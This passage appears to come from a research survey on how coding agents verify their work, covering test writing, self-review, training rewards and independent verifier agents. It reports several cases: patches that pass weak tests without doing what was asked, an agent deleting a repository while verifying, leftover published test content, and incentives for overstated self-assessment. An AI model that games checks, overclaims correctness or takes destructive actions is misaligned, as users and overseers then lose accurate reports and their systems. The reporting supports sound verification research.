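If an agent's own tests are such weak evidence, writing them may not improve the work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using six models on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent software included a recommendation to test unusual cases but let each model choose how.

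The models differed widely in how often they wrote test files. GPT-5.2 created a new test file in 2.4 per cent of tasks and solved 71.8 per cent of all tasks. MiniMax M2 created one in 98.6 per cent and solved 61.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, which solved the most, created one in 83.6 per cent, so the better models did not always write test files less often.

Many of these files were closer to experiments than to tests. Across five models (the study left out GPT-5.2 because it wrote so few), they contained 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, which fail if a value does not meet a stated condition. Printing is a good way to find out what unfamiliar code does, but it works as a check only if the agent recognises a wrong value.

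To see whether the test files affected the outcome, the researchers changed the instructions for four models. They asked two to write at least one new test file and told the other two not to write any.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks in which it started or stopped writing test files | Solved before | Solved after | Change in text processed (input tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 466 of 500 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
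| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 184 of 500 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 340 of 500 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 373 of 500 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number under the old and new instructions, but it solved 27 tasks only under the old ones and 27 others only under the new ones. With one attempt per task under each set of instructions, chance alone could produce many such changes.

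Tests may still be useful despite these results. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of 6 points would matter to most users. Models told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a command, so the experiment did not remove self-verification. Some of the original attempts also used slightly different software. Chen and colleagues' results do suggest that writing a new test file often takes substantial extra resources when the agent could check its work in other ways, at least for repairs in projects that already have tests.

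The amount of testing an agent does is a poor sign of whether it succeeded. Among attempts with new test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times in tasks they failed to solve and 4.82 times in tasks they solved. Hard problems probably require more attempts and more test runs, so many test runs may mean only that the agent was struggling.

### Running the finished product

A program can fail as a whole even when its unit tests pass and its printed values look right, as happened with the features Claude built before it had a browser. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models each make 15 attempts at building a task-management service with seven components, working from specifications in five formats. Canedo recorded in how many attempts each model ran its own demonstration program at least once.

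| Model | Attempts in which it ran the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash typically wrote its files and stopped after about 12 turns. Canedo treats how often a model runs its demonstrations as a sign of capability and advises against trusting code from an agent that has not run it. The advice is sound, but the link with capability is weaker than the table suggests. A judging model gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a lower average score than GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, although Haiku ran its demonstrations more often, and it scored Gemini 2.5 Flash above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ranking the models by how often they ran their demonstrations also groups them by company, so differences in how the companies train their models could explain much of the pattern.

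Canedo's percentages are unlikely to hold elsewhere, because they come from 15 attempts per model at a single system, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Luo and colleagues found near-universal checking, but they used a looser standard. They counted looking to see whether a file existed as a check, while Canedo counted only attempts in which the agent ran the program.

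## Prompting and training agents to check their own work

Coding agents check nearly every solution they finish, but their checks miss about four in ten of the faulty ones. Telling agents to check more often would therefore help less than improving the checks. Developers can improve them by changing what the agent reads before and during its work, or by training the model further.

### Asking for a second opinion

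The simplest method is to ask a model to review its answer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote an answer, commented on it and revised it using those comments, with no further training. Performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from writing dialogue to mathematics.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that several encouraging self-correction results depended on help a model would not have in practice. Some earlier experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues had models review their answers with and without this help.

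| Model and questions | First answer | Reviewed, stopping at the correct answer | Reviewed twice, without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *g* the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes accuracy by

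(1 − *a*)*g* − *ah*.

If the review stops whenever the answer is correct, it never makes a correct answer wrong (*h* is zero), so it cannot lower accuracy. Without that safeguard, a review can make correct answers wrong, and GPT-4 already answers 95.5 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly before any review. The review therefore raises its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects (*g*) is more than 21 times the share of correct answers it makes wrong (*h*).

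Huang and colleagues traced one of the gains in *Self-Refine*, on a constrained writing task, to the revision prompt, which described the requirements more fully than the original prompt. When they put the fuller description into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, compared with the 67.0 that Madaan and colleagues had reached after revision, and a review then lowered the score to 75.1. The other gains may not have the same explanation. A model can make a conversational reply more helpful without having to find an error in it, whereas a mathematical answer is right or wrong.

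Later results suggest that stronger models are not automatically better at correcting their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94 per cent accuracy corrected 16.7 per cent of its errors without outside help, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent and a Claude model 29.1 per cent. The DeepSeek model's few errors were probably harder to correct. By the formula above, its corrections add one percentage point to its accuracy, and a review would cancel that gain if it changed slightly more than 1 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones. Asking the models to locate the error first lowered their correction rates. The Claude model's rate fell to 12.8 per cent when it worked from its own hints.

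A second look can still be useful if it helps the user identify which answers to distrust. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence. Phalod compared this with the average log-probability of the words in the chosen answer, which requires no second look. Each measure was scored by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

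On difficult science questions, the second look raised this score from 0.555 to 0.886 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667. A distilled DeepSeek model fell from 0.614 to 0.494, and TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so TinyLlama tended to assign higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. These results fit the idea that a model can detect a slip on a second reading but will repeat a misconception, though Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions do not separate these kinds of error cleanly. Part of Qwen's large gain on the science questions also reflects a weak baseline, since 0.555 is barely better than chance. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them was often the better practical choice, and it requires no extra computation.

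### Telling a coding agent to verify

A coding agent can run commands when it checks its work, so the results for unaided reasoning may understate how much a prompt can help it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested this with seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. They used about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench for command-line work and SWE-bench Verified for software repair, with three attempts per task. Their basic instruction was for the agent to run what it had built through its intended interface, inspect the output and fix any defects. Without this instruction, the agents solved 55.1 per cent of the command-line tasks and 70.9 per cent of the repairs.

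| What the agent received | Command-line tasks (points) | Software repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| The same instruction, added to the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| A system reminder after each edit | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| On finishing: a request to inspect its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| On finishing: a request to run and check the work | +2.6 | −0.5 |
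| On finishing: a rejection and an order to continue | +4.0 | +5.3 |

These are averages over the seven models. Figures for individual models are noisy, because a single attempt can move a model's result by about a point. With the instruction in the system prompt, individual changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points for Kimi-K2.7-Code on command-line tasks to a gain of 12.6 points for MiniMax-M2.5 on repairs.

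Small average effects are also consistent with the test-file study described earlier, in which Chen and colleagues told two models to write tests. The upper ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals were gains of 2.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because writing a test file is a narrower task than running the product.

With the instruction, agents wrote slightly less text on average, which suggests that it changed what they checked more than how much they checked. In one case without the instruction, MiniMax-M2.5 inspected its output files and counted their rows but overlooked a requirement about the direction of the links in a network. With the instruction, it returned to that requirement and passed.

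Agents may check a finished solution almost every time, but Zhang and colleagues found a recognisable check after only 6 to 14 per cent of edits before the next edit or the end of the run. When agents received a reminder as a user message after an edit, they ran a command within two turns in at least 90 per cent of cases on the command-line tasks. Some of those commands did not test everything the task required. Kimi confirmed that a document compiled but not that its word substitutions were allowed, and DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a rewritten database query returned the same results but not that it was fast enough.

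Rejecting an agent's work had more effect than politely asking it to inspect its changes. Agents typically took 12 to 19 further steps after a rejection phrased as a user message, compared with 4 to 6 after a request. The rejection designs cost about 1.5 to 1.75 times as much as ordinary runs. The rejection worked by making the agent search again, whether or not anything was wrong. It did not identify a fault, and the agent still did all the checking. Zhang and colleagues advise against this kind of self-checking because of its cost, and found a separate critic better value.

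More checking also broke working results. One task was to set up a repository that published its contents to a website. Qwen3.7-Max passed when it was not told to verify its work. When told to verify, it deleted the repository to prepare another test, lost the publishing mechanism and failed. When asked to recheck the same task, Kimi published test content and did not remove it. In terms of the formula for reviews, an agent that can act on its surroundings has additional ways to raise *h*.

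The modest gains on code did not extend to visual work. Zhang and colleagues had raters compare games, interactive product models and similar pieces without telling them which agent had been instructed to verify its work. The raters preferred the work done without that instruction by 3.2 percentage points.

### Giving the agent something to learn from a check

Every agent in that experiment could already run its work, so the prompts gave none of them a new source of evidence. In the case described at the outset, connecting Claude to a browser did provide one, because Claude could find that a button did nothing when clicked, which it could not have learned by rereading its work. An agent gains from a check to the extent that the result could differ from what it expects. This is a better explanation of when self-checking works than the amount of reflection involved.

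Letting an agent run commands is not enough to make its self-checks reliable either. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* describes a trial in which the open Qwen3-Coder-30B model attempted all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. After submitting a patch, the agent made up to three audits, in which it could read the code, run tests and revise its work. Between 78 and 85 per cent of the audits changed no code. The agent solved only 184 issues (37 per cent), so many of those audits must have left a wrong patch in place. A single attempt with no audits solved 189 issues in less than a quarter of the steps.

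The same model did much better when the software around it required a more informative test. The agent wrote a test meant to reproduce the reported fault, and the software ran it with and without the patch. A test that passed both times had not reproduced the fault, so it earned no credit. A search built on this comparison solved 264 issues, or 52.8 per cent. The search also tried several locations and approaches, so the comparison does not account for all of the improvement, but removing it lowered the share of issues solved to 47.4 per cent.

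Even this arrangement can accept a patch that does not do what the user asked. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Calling a method named "flush" was supposed to send waiting text to the output immediately. A Qwen model instead made the program flush after every write and left the method doing nothing. The project's test wrote some text, called the method, wrote again, and then checked only whether a flush had happened at any point, so it passed.

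When Gao cleared the record just before calling the method, no flush followed. The patch had also broken outputs that accept text but have no flush function. The project's test failed on the old code and passed on the new, so running it with and without the patch would not have exposed either problem. The agent needed a check that isolated the operation the user had named. Gao also tried adding a checklist to the instructions. One of 12 attempts with the checklist ended in a supported repair, compared with two of 12 with ordinary instructions. The trial was too small to support conclusions about checklists in general.

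### Learning from a stronger model's corrections

Training can build self-checking into the model, whereas prompts have to be repeated in every task and compete with other instructions. Luo and colleagues measured how often agents detect and repair their own errors, then tried to improve three Qwen3.5 models by showing them how a stronger model would have continued.

In this method, the weaker model, the student, works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution. The stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, with an instruction to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again. Luo and colleagues kept only the runs that the task's official grader accepted. They deleted the instruction to check and trained the student to imitate the stronger model's part of each run. The student thus learned to check and repair solutions without being prompted.

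In ordinary distillation, the teacher does the whole task and the student imitates all of it. The student therefore sees how the teacher corrects the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from the student's. Luo and colleagues compared the two methods using the same tasks and between 7,419 and 7,573 examples per model.

| Student | Command-line tasks: untrained | Ordinary distillation | Teacher takes over | Software repair: untrained | Ordinary distillation | Teacher takes over |
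|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The training tasks were all command-line work, so the software repair tasks test how well the training transfers. Ordinary distillation made the student models worse at software repair, while the new method kept their performance about the same or improved it slightly.

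To test their explanation, the researchers trained the smallest student on one teacher's continuations of candidates from different models. The student solved 33.3 per cent of the command-line tasks after training on continuations of its own candidates and 29.2 per cent after training on continuations of the teacher's. The difference is in the expected direction, but repeated runs varied by a few points.

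Better checking accounts for only part of the gain. On average, the share of correct first candidates rose by 5.5 percentage points, and the improvement from candidate to final solution grew by 7.2 points. The second figure combines detection with repair, so it would also rise if a student fixed more errors without noticing more of them. Training could hardly have made checking more frequent, because all three students already checked more than 99 per cent of their candidates.

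Because the filter keeps only examples that end in success, the student gets no examples of its teacher recognising a fault, failing to fix it and reporting the failure. The filter also accepts a careless check as readily as a thorough one when the candidate happened to be correct.

### Learning to judge an answer

Another approach is to reward models for judging their own answers accurately. Chen and colleagues had three small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems, then showed each model one of its own answers and asked whether it was correct. The model earned a reward when its verdict matched the result of checking the answer against the reference answer. The researchers gave each model equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, so calling everything correct would have earned no more than guessing.

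This makes it possible to compare how learning to solve affects judging with how learning to judge affects solving. The table gives the models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Model | Untrained | Rewarded for solving | Rewarded for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The largest model is a partial exception to the earlier finding that learning to solve problems does not reliably improve judgement. Training it to solve problems made it almost as good at judging as the version trained to judge. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, so it is unclear whether the gap would narrow further with size.

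The other direction, training models to judge so that they solve better, looks more promising. Models rewarded only for judging solved about as many problems as those rewarded for solving. The smallest model solved 21.7 per cent with judging rewards and 20.2 per cent with solving rewards, and the largest solved 38.4 and 38.9 per cent. The models rewarded for judging also needed much less reasoning, with the largest using about a quarter as much text.

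However, "about as many" is a modest standard for the smallest model. With answers chosen by majority vote over many attempts, training it to solve problems had raised its scores by only 1 to 2 points on three of four benchmarks and lowered its score on the fourth. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the largest model the best average, 40.3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the training affected unprompted correction. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve, although it was not told to look for errors. This supports the possibility that different checking habits reinforce one another because they share parameters.

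The method needs a reference answer for every training problem, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct. A model that correctly labels an answer "wrong" through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that found the error.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, addressed this weakness in a system for writing mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with a reference, so someone has to read it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built up the reading in layers:

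1. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, and 0 for fundamentally flawed.
2. A model, the verifier, learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score. Its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the experts' score and *s′* the verifier's.
3. The verifier could earn full marks by predicting a low score for a bad proof and inventing the faults. The experts therefore rated a sample of its critiques as well, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings, which became part of the verifier's reward.
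4. A third model, the generator, learned to write proofs and assess them. It had to follow each proof with a critique and a score in the verifier's format.

The generator's reward, for an answer in the right format, was

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*.

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the generator's own score for it, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's critique. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator's assessment identifies and explains the faults, and 0 if it calls the proof correct. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

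The formula rewards admitting a known fault more than expressing doubt. Suppose the generator gives a proof a 60 per cent chance of being perfect and a 40 per cent chance of being worthless, and that its critique would get the same rating in every case. Claiming a perfect score then earns an average of 0.144 from the second term, claiming 0.5 earns 0.12, and claiming 0 earns 0.096. The generator therefore does best by claiming a perfect score whenever success is more likely than failure.

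The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. For each problem, it generated 64 candidate proofs, critiqued each one 64 times, and went through up to 16 rounds of revision. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. When the generator used its own scores to choose the best of 32 attempts, the chosen proofs were much better than average, although DeepSeek's own verifier judged their quality. These results reflect the whole system, so they do not show how much the self-assessment term contributed.

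The generator also learned to assess itself under explicit supervision. Its prompt contained the marking scheme and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The researchers say they made the model aware of its reward by design. If the model assesses itself honestly under those conditions, it could be doing so from a general habit of candour or because it expects to be caught, and the training encourages either.

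### Rewarding tests that reject wrong repairs

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* describes a reward for the quality of a coding agent's own tests. The reward depends on how many wrong programs a test rejects, so an agent earns little by writing easy tests and passing them, which was a danger with earlier rewards of this kind.

The agent, again Qwen3-Coder-30B, first learned to imitate past repair attempts, with more weight on the better ones. In the reinforcement stage, it wrote both a patch and a test for each issue. The training software then produced faulty variants of the patch, for instance by shifting a boundary or reversing a condition, and added the agent's other attempts at the same issue. It removed every program that passed the benchmark's official tests and ran the agent's test on the rest. The test counted as rejecting a program only if one of its assertions failed; a crash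 did not count.

A correct patch earned 3 points. The test earned the share of wrong programs it rejected, plus 0.5 if it rejected them all. It lost 0.5 if it accepted the agent's own patch when that patch was wrong, and 0.25 if it rejected a patch that was right. For example, if the agent's patch is wrong and there are eight other wrong programs, a test that rejects all nine earns 1.5, while a test that rejects six of the eight but accepts the patch earns 0.25. Smaller rewards for the choice of edits and the working process could not outweigh the reward for a correct patch.

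Comparisons from the same starting model separate the effects of the different rewards, on 270 issues that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Training | Issues solved | Share of accepted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Plus a reward for correct patches | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Plus a reward for tests that reject wrong programs | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Plus extra credit for the particular conditions that caught them | 43.0% | 41.7% |

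Rewarding only correct patches made the agent better at repair but left its tests almost as unreliable as before. Chen and colleagues' smaller models showed a similar pattern. The tests improved when the reward covered them directly. The typical test contained no stated conditions before the reinforcement stage and 11 afterwards.

The agent's tests became more accurate, not just stricter. On a fixed collection of patches, they rejected 87.4 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 73.0 after imitation, and accepted 80.0 per cent of the right ones, up from 72.0. In a further experiment, the researchers combined the original model's patches with the trained model's tests, and the share of issues solved rose from 31.9 to 36.5 per cent, so better tests helped even when the ability to write patches stayed the same.

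Fewer than half of the patches that passed the trained agent's tests were correct, so a pass was still weak evidence of correctness. The tests were also best at catching the kinds of fault used in training. They rejected 91 per cent of variants made by methods used in training, but 74 per cent of the wrong patches that other systems had written in genuine attempts at a fix, which are closer to what an agent encounters in its work.

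### Whether the grader has only moved up a level

All four training methods depend on outside judgments of correctness. Luo and colleagues used the official grader to choose their examples, Chen and colleagues used reference answers, DeepSeek used mathematicians, and the method that rewarded tests used the benchmark's own tests to decide which programs were wrong. A sceptic could say that none of these agents has learned to take responsibility for its work, since the developer now grades its checks instead.

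This describes the training accurately, and the training probably has to work this way. A model that is the only judge of its own verdicts has no incentive to find fault, so it tends to collapse into approving everything, as described earlier. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* says that "a proposer scoring its own work cannot be wrong". People also learn to check their work from teachers who know the answers.

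Whether the objection matters depends on what the agent can do without the grader. An agent that had only learned to predict one grader should lose its advantage on unfamiliar work, but these agents mostly kept theirs. The reward for better tests raised the share of issues solved by 8.3 percentage points on the training issues and by 7.8 points in software projects excluded from training. Chen and colleagues' models became better at judging another model's solutions after practising on their own solutions. The evidence for Luo and colleagues' method is weaker, because two students gained 2 to 4 points on unfamiliar repairs and the third lost 2. These agents have learned something about checking that works without the external grader, at least on similar tasks.

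The objection is stronger when the external grader is incomplete. Suppose a user asks for an error message that names the missing file, but the official tests don't examine the message. The agent writes a test for it, and that test rejects a patch that the official tests accept. The training software counts this as a wrongful rejection and deducts 0.25. Unless the agent fixes the message first, it would have scored higher by ignoring that part of the request. This situation cannot be rare, because in METR's comparison maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed official tests of this kind. Grading the agent's checks this way therefore teaches it not to check what the original grader misses.

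DeepSeek's layers are a partial answer, because judging a criticism is easier than finding a fault. Someone who could not spot a gap in a proof may still recognize that it is real once it is pointed out. An hour of expert work can therefore support more checking than if the expert graded proofs directly. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues used no new human labels. They collected many critiques of each proof, used the meta-verifier to discard unfounded ones, and labelled a proof correct if no valid criticism remained. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

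Repeated critiques help with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each critique has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a fault, the chance that 16 critiques all miss it is less than 3 per cent. But if the verifier never detects some type of fault, even a thousand critiques will miss it. The flawed proof then enters the next round of training labelled as correct, which trains the new verifier to accept the same mistake. Human spot checks remain the only protection against this, and they have to include proofs that the system rates as correct with high confidence.

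### Which parts of ownership improved

An agent that takes responsibility for the quality of its work does several things, from starting checks unprompted to behaving the same way when nobody is checking. The four methods cover some of these behaviors more fully than others.

| Method | What improved | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher's corrections, Luo and colleagues | Turning the agent's own wrong candidates into correct solutions | Detection separately from repair; truthful reports |
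| Judging one's own answers, Chen and colleagues | Accuracy of verdicts on request; unprompted recovery from planted mistakes | Whether the stated reasons are sound; work without a reference answer |
| Graded self-assessment, Shao and colleagues | Admitting and explaining faults; repair over repeated rounds | Assessment without a request for it |
| Tests that reject wrong programs, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | The power of the agent's tests; agreement between its tests and the official ones | Requirements outside the official tests; what the agent tells the user |

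The clearest improvement was in agents' ability to repair errors. Starting a check was never the main difficulty for coding agents, and two of the methods required one anyway, since the generator had to assess its proof and the repair agent had to write a test. DeepSeek came closest to rewarding truthful reports, but it rewarded critiques written for a grader in a fixed format, which differ from messages to a user who may not know what to ask. None of the reported gains comes from comparing agents that expected their work to be checked with agents that did not. Developers can therefore train an agent to check its work better, but these results do not show whether it would check as carefully if it believed nobody would look.

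## What a separate reviewing agent adds

Training improved agents' checks, but more than half of the patches that passed the best-trained agent's own tests were still wrong. Engineers of critical software do not rely on the developers' own checks alone. The standard IEEE 1012 describes how a verification team should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, requires more independent verification when a failure would have more serious consequences.

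Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt these ideas to agents. They want the verifier, the agent that checks the work, to be outside the control of the builder that produced it. They distinguish several kinds of independence:

- **Context:** the verifier does not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, from which it could pick up a misreading of the request.
- **Model:** the verifier runs on a different model, whose training may have left it with different blind spots.
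- **Incentive:** the verifier gains nothing when the builder's work passes.

### Independent work with overlapping faults

A second check is most useful if it misses different faults from the first. Suppose that two checkers each miss 40 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 16 per cent of faults escape both. But suppose that a quarter of the faults are so hard that neither checker ever finds them, and that each misses 20 per cent of the others. Each still misses 40 per cent overall, yet 28 per cent now escape both. In general, if *θ* is the chance that a checker of a given kind misses a particular fault, the share that two such checkers both miss is

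E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The variance is large when some faults are much harder to find than others, and separating the checkers does nothing to reduce it.

The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Some engineers had proposed running several independently written programs side by side and taking the majority answer. To test this, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

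The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests. Some students had made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from different universities also failed together, so common teaching does not easily explain the shared failures.

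Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem, and they concluded only that extra versions may help less than they would if their failures were independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent the shared faults.

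*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Groups of agent-written programs were more reliable on average than single programs. This does not show that the programs failed independently, because voting can help even when some failures overlap.

### A verifier with a fresh context

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier finds faults that the builder's own tests miss. They used three small services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Each had a specification with ten requirements. They wrote the first service themselves, and models from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the other two. The services had 46 seeded faults, which are deliberate errors used to measure how much a set of tests can detect. Each fault was a small change to a correct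 program, and the changed program still passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each service and tests for it. A verifier then wrote further tests in a new conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the builder's code as well. It also received altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch. When the builder's program failed one of the verifier's tests, the builder received the failing input and the requirement the program had violated, but not the test itself. The researchers ran each service five times and registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

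| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Tests that wrongly rejected the reference program | Correct programs blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context, code in view | 93.7% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context, both stages | 95.4% | 0.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 85.1% | 2.3% | 0 |

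The two-stage verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults and worse on one, with no difference on the other 34 (*p* = 0.006). The faults behind the difference tended to involve subtle interactions that the builder had implemented correctly but not tested. In the payment service, for example, a key attached to each payment prevented a retry from charging the customer twice. The specification tied the key to the user, and one seeded fault tied it to the login session instead. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one in ten opportunities, while the verifier's tests caught them six times.

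The verifier also identified gaps in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left open whether an empty payment key was valid. The two-stage verifier flagged this omission in all five runs, while the builder never did.

GPT-5.5, a model from another provider, did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The study tested only one alternative model, so the gap could be due to the change of provider or to a difference in testing ability.

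The advantage of a fresh context is also less certain than it looks from the *p*-value. The two-stage verifier used about 126,000 tokens per run on top of the builder's work, and no builder received the same extra budget for its own tests. The advantage came from two of the three services. On the third, equipment loans, the builder and the same-model verifiers each detected 14 of the 15 faults.

Every program the builder delivered was already correct, so the verifier could not have improved any of them, and the study cannot show how many of a builder's own mistakes a verifier would catch. The verifier's tests would be useful if a later change introduced one of the faults.

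The verifier did, however, block correct programs. At first the two-stage version blocked 14 of 15, mostly because the researchers' software ran some tests without the inputs they needed. The builder noticed this in one run and left its code unchanged. With those tests run properly, the verifier still blocked eight correct programs, although fewer than 1 per cent of its tests were wrong. When a program must pass every test, even rare bad tests can often block correct programs. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a set of 70 independent tests will include a bad one about half the time. Sion and April therefore want a person to see the disputed tests and decide whether to release the program.

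### When the separate tests are weak

The builder in that study could ignore a mistaken test, but a weaker agent might change its code to satisfy one. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this risk on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs described earlier. One agent read the reported issue and the faulty code and wrote a test. The surrounding software kept the first test that failed on the faulty code. A second agent then wrote a patch and could revise it up to five times using the test's results, but could not edit the test.

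A test can fail on faulty code and still check for the wrong behaviour. Tao and colleagues therefore counted how often a model wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed once the original programmers' fix was in place. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did so in only 22.2 per cent of attempts before this training. Training it to imitate 5,000 attempts by a stronger model raised the rate to 39.6 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2 per cent. The reward in reinforcement learning also depended on how well the test separated correct patches from wrong ones.

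The table shows the share of issues solved when the repair agent, also a Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model, worked with tests from different sources.

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

A separate agent, working in a separate context, wrote tests for two repair agents. When the test-writing model was untrained, its tests made both repair agents worse. After training, the same arrangement helped. Using a separate tester can stop a builder from shaping its own test, but it can't make up for a tester that misunderstands the issue.

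The fully trained pair gained 11.4 points, of which 7.1 came from a better repair agent working without tests and 4.3 from adding the trained tester. The pair used more compute than the single agent, so the comparison does not show that a second agent is the best use of the extra compute.

Good tests may still cover too little. On SWE-bench Pro, where issues tend to involve more separate behaviours, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its success rate by only 0.7 points, while the official tests raised it by 11.8. The Qwen tester, trained only on Python, produced a valid test for 66.7 per cent of Rust issues but 2.4 per cent of Java issues.

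### Reviewers that break or approve too much

Many review tools read the code and suggest or make changes without writing tests. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. One model wrote a solution, then a reviewer read it without being able to run it and returned either the original or a corrected version.

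| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

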